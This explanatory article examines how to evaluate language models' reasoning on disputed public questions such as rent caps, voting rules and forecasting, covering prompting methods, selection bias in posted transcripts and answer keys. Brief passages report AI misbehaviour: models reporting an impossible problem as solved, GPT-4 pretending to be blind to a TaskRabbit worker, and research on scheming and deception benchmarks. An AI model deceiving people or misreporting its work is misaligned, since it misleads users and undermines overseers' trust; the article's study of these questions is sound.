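# Measuring how well language models reason about societal questions under different prompting methods

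## What is being measured when a language model reasons about a societal question?

A societal question is a question of public concern on which informed people disagree, such as whether to cap rents, how many immigrants to admit, or how fast to cut carbon emissions. Most of these questions mix facts, predictions and values. Many people now put them to language models and get several paragraphs of fluent argument in reply. Researchers want to know how good the reasoning in these replies is, and whether prompting the model differently would improve it. They can score answers to school mathematics problems against an answer key, but no key exists for the disputed part of a question about rent caps or carbon taxes. Researchers therefore first have to decide what to measure.

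### Models, prompts and reasoning traces

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Strictly, the model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. In the book's example, the text so far is "so long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The user's starting text is the prompt, and the continuation is the model's answer.

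Because of the random draw, the same prompt can produce different answers on different attempts, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues note in *How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of prompting. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. Lecture slides from the University of Washington give the rule, in which *s(w)* is the model's raw score for token *w* and *T* is the temperature:

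$$P_T(w) = \frac{e^{s(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{s(w')/T}}$$

A low temperature makes the most likely token more likely, while a high one spreads probability more evenly across tokens. In the example above, a temperature of 0.5 would raise "all" from 44 to 58 per cent, and a temperature of 2 would lower it to 35 per cent. The effect on a policy question can be large. Suppose a model endorses a rent cap in 60 of 100 runs. Someone who asks once gets a firm yes or a firm no, and cannot tell that the model often gives the other answer.

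A language model often writes a reasoning trace, which is the text that leads up to its answer. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, divide such an exchange into the query, the trace and the answer. Developers train reasoning models to write a trace without being told to. OpenAI released an early one, o1-preview, in September 2024. Many current models let the user adjust the reasoning effort, meaning how much text the model may write before answering. According to Jurafsky and Martin, developers give these models problems that take several steps and have a clear right answer, such as mathematics, logic or legal puzzles, and reward them for correct solutions. A question such as "Should the city cap rents?" has no clear right answer to reward. Skill at the training problems may carry over to such questions, but this needs to be tested.

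### Prompting methods

A prompting method is a fixed way of putting a question to a model. One catalogue, the Prompt Report, identified 58 such methods, according to *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025). Here are eight common methods, applied to the rent question.

| Method | What happens | Sample line of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model gives the answer alone | "Should the city cap rents? Reply yes or no, with no explanation." |
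| Chain-of-thought | The model reasons before it answers | "Should the city cap rents? Let's think step by step." |
| Worked examples | The prompt shows solved cases first | "Here are three policy questions with good answers. Now answer a fourth." |
| Self-critique | The model revises its own draft | "List the weakest points in your answer, then rewrite it." |
| Vote | The researcher asks many times and takes the commonest answer | "Give your reasons, then end with yes or no." (sent 20 times) |
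| Persona | The prompt assigns a role or identity | "You are a housing economist. Should the city cap rents?" |
| Simulated debate | Copies of the model argue, and a judge decides | "You oppose the cap. Answer your opponent's last point." |
| Search | The model looks up sources first | "Find recent evidence on rent caps, cite it, then answer." |

The direct prompt usually serves as the baseline. Chain-of-thought prompting goes back to *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which tested whether a model would do better on word problems if it first saw similar problems with the steps written out. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after seeing examples that gave only answers. When the examples included steps, it wrote that 23 minus 20 leaves 3 and that 3 plus 6 makes 9, which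 is correct. Researchers later found that a bare instruction could have the same effect, and *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) quotes the best-known wording, "Let's think step by step." Most people now mean this kind of instruction when they refer to a chain-of-thought prompt.

The methods overlap, since a persona prompt can also include an instruction to reason step by step, and a vote can use any prompt in the table. Reasoning models also complicate the baseline because they may write a long trace even when told to answer in one word. Comparing direct and chain-of-thought prompts on such a model may therefore mean comparing two amounts of step-by-step reasoning.

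### What "Should the city cap rents?" contains

Part of the question is factual, such as whether the law allows a rent cap. In June 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled a rent-control ballot initiative unconstitutional, as Schofield and Ferland reported in *Tenants 'blindsided' by Supreme Judicial Court ruling on rent control measure* (2026). A model that tells a Massachusetts tenant that the initiative is still on the ballot is wrong, whatever anyone thinks of rent control. If its training text ends before June 2026, it will probably make this mistake unless it searches for current information.

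Some claims are predictions, such as "If the cap takes effect in January, builders will start fewer apartments in the next two years than in the last two." Nobody can check this today, but anyone with the building records can check it two years from now. A sensible answer gives a probability, and judging those probabilities requires many predictions, because a model that gave this one a 70 per cent chance was not necessarily wrong if construction rose.

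The claim that the cap *causes* builders to build less is harder to check. Construction might instead fall because interest rates rose. Testing the causal claim directly would require comparing the city with the same city without a cap, which nobody can observe, so the evidence has to come from studies of other places and times. Kholodilin (2024), in *Rent Control Effects through the Lens of Empirical Research*, reviewed those studies and concluded that controls slow the growth of the rents they cover and have a wide range of adverse effects. *Rent Control* (2024), Kholodilin's shorter report for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, counts the studies by result. Of 65 studies of controlled rents, 56 found that controls lowered them. Of 16 studies of construction, 11 found less building, 4 found no effect and 1 found more. Of 17 studies of uncontrolled rents,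 14 found that they rose.

A count like this weights careful and careless studies equally, and it lumps strict freezes together with mild limits on yearly increases. It supports the claim that rent controls have usually reduced construction, but it does not establish that a particular mild cap would. Still, a model's answer is wrong if it states that no evidence shows harm to construction, or that all of it does.

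The remaining part of the question is a value judgement. Even if everyone agreed that the cap would keep 5,000 tenants in their homes and raise rents for 5,000 newcomers, they could still disagree about whether to adopt it. Kholodilin acknowledges that some effects, such as higher home ownership or lower inequality, look good to some people and bad to others, and that this has to be settled through politics. The same report recommends a cap only if a cost-benefit analysis shows a net gain. But to calculate the net gain, someone has to decide how much a tenant's security counts against a newcomer's rent, which is itself a value judgement.

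Marking a model against the majority in an opinion poll does not measure how well it reasons about a societal question. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Discerning What Matters*, using the example of a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematics questions. It would reproduce their mistakes, including the common belief that division always makes a number smaller, and nobody would credit it with knowing mathematics. Similarly, a model that correctly reports that most residents favour a cap is right about what residents favour, but has not shown that the cap is a good idea.

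Value judgements can still be better or worse. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that where reasonable people disagree, a model should be reasonable in the way people expect of one another. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, it should give adequate reasons for them, it should treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be understandable. A model could fail that standard on rents by favouring tenants in one city and landlords in another when the cases differ only in the city's name. Of the survey's 69 papers on the moral competence of language models, 52 compared the model's judgements with a reference standard, and only 10 assessed whether the judgements were reasonable.

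### Five qualities, and how they come apart

A yes or no answer reveals little about reasoning. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a model can reach a correct answer by recalling a sentence from its training text, following a loose association between words, or working through a chain of steps, and that the score is the same in each case. For example, a model can repeat the stock line from introductory economics that "rent control reduces the supply of housing" without using any information about the city in the prompt. Researchers therefore look at several qualities, and a model can have any one of them while lacking another.

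*Accuracy* is how closely a model's checkable claims and predictions match the truth. A common measure for predictions is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between stated probabilities and what happened. A model can be accurate and still argue badly, and how often this happens depends a great deal on the task and on how strictly someone checks the reasoning. Wei and colleagues read 50 correct solutions to word problems and found faulty reasoning in two. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a figure of 51.8 per cent for correct answers with invalid reasoning on an olympiad-level set. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) scored 10,734 traces from three models of seven or eight billion parameters and judged the reasoning flawed behind 50 to 69 per cent of correct answers, with the worst results on questions that require world knowledge. Today's best models are far stronger, so these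 percentages probably don't apply to them. The problem is still serious for policy questions, where a random guess between yes and no is right half the time.

*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. If a model gives each of 100 cities a 30 per cent chance of adopting a rent cap next year, and 30 of them do, it is perfectly calibrated. But its forecasts are nearly useless to a landlord in any particular city, because they do not separate the cities that will adopt one from those that won't.

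*Consistency* is giving the same answer when someone repeats a question or changes it in ways that should not matter. The model with the outdated training text can be highly consistent, answering that the Massachusetts initiative is on the ballot every time it is asked, across twenty different wordings.

*Argument quality* is how well the stated reasons support the conclusion. It has several parts. The grading sheet in *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) has separate 1 to 5 scores for coherence and factuality, so a coherent argument based on invented statistics can score high on coherence and low on factuality. A good argument can also lead to a wrong prediction. A model might weigh the studies fairly and forecast a fall in construction, but construction could boom because the city relaxes its zoning rules that same year. A model may also fail to act on a good step in its reasoning. *Language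 models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) describes models that identified a problem as impossible and then reported it as solved.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a reasoning trace reflects the process that produced the answer. Lee and Hockenmaier note that many papers instead use the word for whether the text agrees with the question and with its own earlier steps. A reader can check that agreement by reading the trace, but testing whether the trace reflects the process behind the answer requires an experiment. None of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed ran such an experiment on moral justifications. A faithful trace can also be a bad argument. Suppose a model advises against a cap and writes that its reason is that the user owns three apartment buildings and would dislike the cap. If the user's interest did decide the answer,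 the trace is faithful, but it is worthless as an argument about what the city should do.

### Reasoning quality and political leaning

None of the five qualities measures stance, the position an answer takes on a disputed issue. Two answers could both accept Kholodilin's counts and still disagree about the cap. One might support it because controls lower the rents they cover, sitting tenants have the most to lose from a sudden increase, and the city should accept slower construction to protect them. The other might oppose it because rents elsewhere in the city tend to rise, so young people and new arrivals pay for that protection, and the city would do better to give poor tenants money. Both could earn high marks. They disagree about whose loss matters more, and a grader who marks one down for its conclusion is grading its stance.

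Neutral answers must also be accurate. "The studies are evenly divided, so it all depends on your values" sounds balanced, but its claim about the studies is false, since 11 of the 16 construction studies found less building and only one found more. A model that gives a neutral answer to every question will look unbiased on a test of stance even when it misstates the evidence.

Leaning and reasoning quality can overlap, though. A model that dismisses small studies when they favour rent control, but relies on equally small ones when they don't, has both a lean and a flaw in its reasoning. Evaluators can detect this by swapping the studies' findings, keeping the methods the same, and checking whether the model's assessment of the methods changes.

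## Why is a persuasive transcript weak evidence?

People arguing about how well a model reasons often post a transcript of one exchange with it. The AI company Opper, for example, published an exchange in which several models, including Grok, were asked which party Swedes should vote for. They declined to name one, and the published text presents their agreement as proof of "a genuinely principled position". A reader could easily conclude that Grok stays neutral on Swedish politics.

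Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, got different results by collecting many texts. They took 97 policy propositions from three Swedish voter guides and added 10 of their own. They combined each proposition with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, press releases and social media captions, from *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026), a collection of prompts based on real users' requests. Each combination had a neutral version, one that called the proposal a good idea and one that called it a bad idea. That made 24,717 prompts for each of six models, or 148,302 in all. Another model then graded the texts on a five-point scale, from wholly for the proposal to wholly against it, and put refusals in a separate category.

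One proposition would require health and education staff to report undocumented migrants. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for), Grok's neutrally prompted texts averaged +1.22, while those of the other five models averaged −0.03. Grok also stood out on crime and gender. Someone who asked Grok for a speech on migration could therefore get one with a lean that its answers to the question about parties did not show.

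Counting model answers has limits too. Bruinsma and colleagues ran each prompt only once and had not finished checking the sorting against human readers. They measured stance, not the quality of the reasoning. They also left out longer conversations, in which earlier messages can affect an answer, according to the press release *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026). Other counts have produced different results. In their study, GPT's texts were mostly neutral on 77 of the 107 propositions, but GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of cases when the Washington Post tested it, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The questions differed, and the model versions may have too. Bruinsma and colleagues published their propositions and tasks, so anyone can try them on GPT-5.5 to look for the cause of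 the difference.

### Selection

Whoever posts a transcript has usually chosen it. Suppose a model's answer about rent caps is excellent one time in ten. If someone asks *n* times, and each answer is excellent with probability *p*, the chance of getting at least one excellent answer is

$$1-(1-p)^n = 1-0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

for 20 tries. The resulting post reveals little about the model. A model that is excellent nine times in ten would almost certainly produce an excellent answer in 20 tries, but the much worse model does so 88 per cent of the time, so the post fits either one about equally well. A single answer that nobody had selected would be better evidence, because the good model is nine times as likely to produce an excellent one.

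A persuasive transcript can be unrepresentative even if nobody cheated. If 1,000 people each ask a model once and one answer in a hundred is excellent, about ten people will get an excellent answer, and they are the most likely to post theirs. Embarrassing answers can be unrepresentative for the same reason, since critics of a model like to share them.

Someone posting a transcript can also choose the writing task, which gives them even more outputs to select from. Bruinsma and colleagues list what Grok wrote about introducing a third legal gender in Sweden when the prompts were worded neutrally. Of 77 responses, 11 were wholly for it, 1 was mostly for it, 25 were neutral, 17 were mostly against it, 20 were wholly against it and 3 were refusals. Someone could portray Grok as progressive by posting any of the 11 unedited, or as conservative by posting any of the 20. The researchers had set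 the temperature to 0, which removes nearly all randomness in the output, so most of this spread probably comes from differences between the tasks.

A run of good answers also proves less than people expect. Say someone has asked about rent caps 30 times and has never seen the model invent a study. A model that invents one in 10 per cent of its answers would still get through 30 answers without doing so about 4 per cent of the time (0.9^30). By the usual 95 per cent standard, the highest failure rate that *n* clean runs leave open is

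$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

If none of n runs contains a reasoning failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For one run the bound is 95 per cent, so a single clean transcript rules out only failure rates above that. The bound falls to 9.5 per cent for 30 runs and 1 per cent for 300. The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and use the same kind of question, so thirty clean answers about rent caps are little evidence of how well the model reasons about immigration.

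Transcripts also go out of date. In *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, Kulp (2025) reports that a team at MIT asked a dozen models 12,000 election questions almost daily from July 2024, and that the traits the models associated with each candidate shifted over time.

### Nim and his trainers

Researchers who studied apes made these same mistakes. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) recount that history in *Lessons from a Chimp* as a warning to people who study whether AI systems scheme, meaning covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend.

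In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to an infant chimpanzee called Washoe. She learned 132 signs in the first few years, and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Francine Patterson's gorilla Koko learned more than 1,000 signs. The researchers recorded the most impressive feats but did not work out how often they would occur by chance. An animal that signs all day will sometimes put two fitting signs together. Without a count of the pairs that didn't fit, nobody could tell whether "water bird" was an invention or a coincidence.

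Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, at first hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees in Africa. But Terrace documented every interaction between Nim and the trainers, and when he reviewed the videos he saw that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Similarly, decades earlier, a horse called Clever Hans had seemed to do arithmetic by stamping a hoof, but he was responding to his trainer, who unknowingly breathed out at the right moment. Terrace's full records also suggested that Nim may simply have kept signing until he got what he wanted. One of his "sentences" ran to 16 signs, all of them repeated requests for an orange, with no grammar. Terrace published his results in 1979, and funders withdrew from the field.

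People who use language models also give cues. For example, the prompt "Explain why rent control always backfires" already contains the conclusion. In the Swedish study, the six models argued for a proposal in 83 to 93 per cent of their texts when the prompt called it a good idea, and against it in 97 to 99 per cent when the prompt called it a bad idea.

Even the neutral prompts may have contained a cue, since the paper's example asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although the two proposals are politically opposed. The simplest explanation is that these models tended to support whatever the prompt proposed. Someone who read only the texts on one proposal would probably mistake this tendency for a political view.

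A transcript therefore needs to include the whole prompt and everything that came before it. One of the best-known stories about GPT-4 is missing this context. In OpenAI's account, the model tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, and pretended to be blind. Summerfield and colleagues add that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit, and that a researcher did the browsing because the model could not. People who retell the story tend to omit these details. Since OpenAI has not released the prompts or the transcript, outsiders cannot tell whether a researcher also hinted that the model should lie.

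Terrace's main lessons also apply to claims about model reasoning: keep the full record, count failures as well as successes, look for cues, and test mundane explanations. As Summerfield and colleagues concede, the analogy with apes fails in one respect, because models improve every few months and a negative result can become outdated as quickly as a positive one. But models are much easier to study than apes. A researcher can send the same prompt 1,000 times, each time in a fresh conversation, and save every word, so there is less excuse for relying on anecdotes.

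### Missing comparisons

People who post a transcript often credit the prompt, saying for example that the model reasoned well about the rent cap because it was told to think step by step or to act as an economist. Testing that claim requires asking the same question with and without the instruction, the same number of times each. Suppose a user tries the direct prompt once and the chain-of-thought prompt five times, and each prompt yields an excellent answer one time in ten. The user has a 10 per cent chance of seeing an excellent answer from the direct prompt and a 41 per cent chance of seeing at least one from the chain-of-thought prompt, so the instruction can appear to help even though it has no effect.

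Comparisons can also show that the obvious reading of a transcript is wrong. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, gave models a passage from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* and the premises of an argument in it, and asked for the conclusion. When the researchers removed the passage, scores barely fell, and some rose. They concluded that the models already knew these famous arguments from training. Nobody could have learned that from the transcripts that included the passage, because a good answer in them would look like the result of careful reading.

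### Readers and fluent text

A model could write "the evidence on construction gives me pause" without having weighed any evidence, because the phrase is common in policy essays. Readers can easily take it as real hesitation, since people tend to attribute beliefs and desires to anything that behaves a little like a person.

Persuasive text can be wrong. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* describes experiments during the 2024 US presidential election in which chatbots argued for a candidate. Arguments based on facts persuaded people more than talk about personality, but the chatbots sometimes got the facts wrong, even though the researchers had told them to be truthful.

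Readers often don't notice when a text has influenced them. beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* gives the abstract of a study in which participants' attitudes moved towards the position their writing assistant favoured. Most of them did not notice that its suggestions were biased or that it had influenced them, and warning them did not prevent the shift. Someone who finds a transcript about rent caps convincing may therefore be reporting its effect on them rather than the quality of its argument.

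### Matching the claim to the evidence

*Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) proposes matching claims to three levels of evidence. The paper is about research that describes failures of AI systems in human terms, such as deception, but the levels also fit claims about reasoning. They would apply to answers about rent caps as follows.

| Level | Example of a claim | What it takes to support it |
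|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | "With this prompt, the model mentions contrary studies in 70 per cent of its answers." | A definition of what counts as a mention, and a count over many answers |
| Functional | "People who read these answers understand the trade-offs better." | Tests on people, with varied prompts and settings |
| Causal-mechanistic | "The model mentions contrary studies because the prompt tells it to reason step by step." | An experiment that changes the suspected cause and tests other explanations |

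Researchers do not have to work through the levels in order. An experiment could show that a prompt changes the answers without showing that the change helps anyone. But people who post transcripts often make a causal claim from one answer, such as that the model "weighed the evidence". Gupta and colleagues count informal reports as behavioural evidence, which is generous because a single transcript doesn't show how often the behaviour occurs.

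Under their checklist, researchers define the behaviour in measurable terms, list lookalikes that do not count, and write down two to five more mundane explanations before drawing conclusions. If the claim is that "the model weighed both sides", those explanations might be that the prompt asked for both sides, that the model reproduced the standard layout of a policy essay, or that the person who posted the transcript kept the best of several answers. Researchers also report who or what did the scoring. Gupta and colleagues scored the same set of outputs with different model graders and cut-off rules, and the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. If scores for the same text can vary that much, one reader's judgement of one transcript deserves little weight.

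### What transcripts are good for

One authentic transcript can refute a claim that something never happens. If a developer says its model never invents studies of rent control, a single unedited example disproves the claim, but it doesn't show how common the problem is. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to judging a tennis player who calls a good serve out. One bad call could be a mistake, and only a pattern would suggest cheating. Still, a rare failure can matter if the harm is serious, and Gupta and colleagues accept that behavioural evidence can justify monitoring a model or investigating further.

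Reading transcripts also exposes faults in tests. DeceptionBench's makers reported 97.1 per cent agreement with human judges, but when Gupta and colleagues audited the test, they found that 18 per cent of its scenarios lacked the facts needed to tell whether an answer was deceptive.

The moral-argument benchmark is an even better example, because its makers tested what the reading suggested. Kierans and colleagues asked twelve models to recover either the conclusion of an argument or its premises. They scored the answers by F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's claims that match the reference answer) with recall (the share of the reference answer that the model found):

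$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The models scored only 0.39 to 0.51 out of 1. The reasoning traces of one model, Claude Opus 4.5, show it attempting the task every time, so its score doesn't seem to come from refusing to engage with moral theories that its training had taught it to resist. The traces do show a mismatch between its answers and the scoring. The model often listed several conclusions when the reference answer had one. If it lists four and one is right, precision is 0.25, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.4. It also split compound claims in two, and the model grader then matched neither half and gave a zero. In other cases it stated the conclusion more abstractly than the reference did.

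Kierans and colleagues then changed the instructions and reran the test on five newer models. When the prompt said how many premises to give, Claude Opus 4.5's score on the questions asking for premises rose from 0.51 to 0.66, and three other models gained about as much. The researchers also gave all five models a single set of instructions that explained the scoring and stated the number of premises, which raised the average score on the whole test from 0.51 to 0.58. Output format had evidently lowered the earlier scores, but the grader's scores agreed only moderately with a human rater's, so the exact size of these gains is uncertain.

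The traces were a poor guide to what would help other models. Asking for only the single most likely conclusion seemed an obvious fix for listing too many, and it raised GPT-5.1's score on those questions to 0.67. But it lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score to 0.20, because that model got no credit whenever its one guess was wrong.

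## How can accuracy be scored when people dispute the answer?

An accuracy score requires an answer key. Researchers can write keys for only parts of a disputed question such as "Should the city cap rents?", and they have four main sources to draw on.

| Answer key | Question it can mark | What it misses | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented facts | "Does state law allow a rent cap?" | What the cap would do | The law changed after researchers wrote the key |
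| Events that later resolve | "Will builders start fewer apartments next year?" | Why it happened | The wording is ambiguous, or officials revise the data |
| Experiments and policy trials | "How far did housing vouchers cut homelessness in this trial?" | Whether the result holds elsewhere | The sample was small and chance moved the result |
| Expert consensus | "Do rent controls usually reduce construction?" | Which effects matter most | The experts share a mistake, or the panel is lopsided |

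### Documented facts

Voting rules make a convenient test because official sources contain the answers and a mistake can keep someone from voting. In June 2026, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni tested six models on the voting rules of ten American states (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). For each state they wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and 5 leading questions built on false or disputed claims. They asked every question in English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. They compiled a full answer to each ordinary question from official sources, including deadlines, exceptions and pending changes to the law. Seven analysts then graded the models' answers against these reference answers.

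In English, 71 per cent of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete. Another 16 per cent were unclear or left out something a voter would need, and 12 per cent were outdated or wrong. Two answers from Meta's model, Muse Spark, put Election Day on 4 November, a day late. In Spanish, the accurate and complete share fell to 55 per cent. GPT-5.5 scored highest in English, at 89 per cent. Four other models scored between 61 and 66 per cent, but their order means little because each model answered only 150 of these questions in English, and sampling error alone is about 8 points either way. The researchers also picked states with recent changes or disputes, where models are most likely to make mistakes.

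The error rate from a test like this depends heavily on what counts as an error. De la Fuente and colleagues could report a failure rate of 29 per cent if incomplete answers count as failures, or 12 per cent if they don't. In a study by the company Forum AI, 90 per cent of chatbots' answers about elections failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection", but just under 36 per cent contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The 90 per cent figure includes judgements about bias and sourcing, on which reasonable graders could differ.

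Counting refusals as failures can reverse a trend. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims 18 per cent of the time in August 2024 and 35 per cent a year later, while their refusals fell from 31 per cent to zero. Subtracting both kinds of failure shows that good answers also rose, from 51 to 65 per cent. Refusals also affect comparisons between countries. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (2026), Lin and Blachez found that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53 per cent of the time, against 24 per cent for Western ones, and attributed the gap mainly to refusals.

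Researchers can score answers about false news stories only after someone has established the facts. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used fact-checks from NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, as its answer key. The fact-checks covered 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. Researchers turned each story into a neutral question ("did this happen?") and a leading one ("why did this happen?"), and put all 30 to six chatbots with web access. One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery. Russia had in fact shelled it, and all six chatbots rejected the premise.

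NPR checked whether each answer opened with a direct correction, whether it accurately analysed the premise or sourcing at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. It counted an answer that did all three as a debunk, one that did none as a complete fail, and anything else as muddled. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Google objected that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that such questions are rare in normal use.

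An answer from Meta AI shows why that objection matters. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, it attributed the story to a French magazine that had never published it. In the sixth paragraph, it added that it could find no official confirmation. NPR did not count this as a debunk, which seems right, because a reader who stopped after the opening would have believed the story.

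A bigger weakness of the design is that all 15 stories were false, so a chatbot that denied every story would have got a perfect score. The test usefully measures resistance to false stories, but it would need some surprising true stories to measure whether chatbots can tell true from false.

### Testing through the developer interface

Researchers often send their questions through an application programming interface (API), a connection for software developers, to collect thousands of answers automatically. De la Fuente and colleagues, who tested five of their six models this way, warn that an API may lack the hidden instructions, content filters and election safeguards that a company adds to its consumer app.

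Companies have used this difference to contest bad results. The largest recent case is a test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which covers seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's search summaries. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9 per cent of October's answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9 per cent could have misled a voter into, for example, missing a deadline. The share of outdated or wrong answers was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT.

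Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface (API), as NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026). The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that Meta and Google had responded to an earlier test with much the same argument, and that Anthropic had said its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot before the API.

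The objection is plausible because of web search. Anthropic explains that Claude learns from a fixed dataset and won't automatically know about recent developments, but can find them when search is on. A test without search may therefore measure the age of the training text. De la Fuente and colleagues switched search on and still found Claude's answers accurate and complete only 64 per cent of the time, so missing search cannot explain all the failures. Researchers could settle the matter by sending the same questions through both routes on the same day and having graders mark the answers without knowing the route. API results still matter to people who use other companies' apps built on these models.

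### Events that resolve

Predictions get their key from the future. Forecasters say that a question *resolves* when its outcome becomes known, and the usual way to mark a set of resolved predictions is the Brier score:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of zero is perfect. Suppose one model gives a 70 per cent chance that construction will fall in the year after a rent cap, and another gives 90 per cent.

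| Forecast | Score if construction falls | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 70 per cent | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| 90 per cent | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 |
| 50 per cent | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If construction falls, the bolder model wins, but one result can't show that it was the better forecaster. Suppose the models made the same forecasts for 100 cities and construction fell in 70 of them. The cautious model would average 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The bold one would average 0.25, no better than somebody who said 50 per cent every time. In general, if the true probability is *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of

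$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term is zero only when the forecaster states the true probability, so exaggerating makes the expected score worse. No forecaster can avoid the second term, which is largest when an event is as likely to happen as not, so raw Brier scores on different sets of questions are not comparable.

ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, applies this kind of scoring to language models. Every two weeks it poses 500 yes-or-no questions (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, 2025). Half are "dataset" questions that software generates from databases, such as whether the Philippines will see more riots than usual over the coming months. The other half are "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether fighting between India and Pakistan will cause at least 100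 uniformed casualties by a given date. The answers don't exist yet, so no model can have memorised them. The scoring adjusts for the difficulty of each question, and the two halves count equally.

Superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate forecasting, set the human standard. In 2025 they had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 (lower is better), and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. Always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend and expected models to match superforecasters around November 2026.

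Models seem to have matched superforecasters earlier than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. The leading entry, from the company Cassi AI, searches for news, combines forecasts from several models and has another model review the reasoning. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute tested whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate and got a p-value of 0.41, meaning that equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least that large about 41 per cent of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. The tests didn't find a significant difference, but this doesn't show that there is none, and the institute's wording, "likely reached parity", reflects that uncertainty.

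### The parity dispute

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts come from a single round in July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts. The models have improved since then, but the human baseline hasn't changed. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that developers now know what kinds of dataset questions to expect, and that about eight superforecasters answered each question, when a basic client project would use at least 16.

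The human baseline dates from 2024, so the institute has to link its questions to 2026's by statistical adjustment. This makes the comparison less certain, but it is unclear which side this favours. The lack of teamwork and updating is a more serious objection. Good Judgment cites randomised trials in which teams consistently beat individual forecasters, so the 2024 scores probably understate what superforecasters can do. But the humans also had an advantage. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 post noted that the benchmark compared single models with the median of a crowd, which usually beats most of the crowd's members. This matters less now because Cassi's entry also combines several models.

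Repeated attempts also make scores harder to trust, because if enough entries are tested, some will do well by luck. ForecastBench had tested more than 500 by August 2026. Good Judgment saw something similar on a preliminary leaderboard, where four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March, but three of them had fallen below by April as more questions resolved.

A model can also score well without reasoning about the event, by copying market prices. Entrants on the main leaderboard receive the market's price for each market question, which is in effect a crowd's probability and is usually accurate. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

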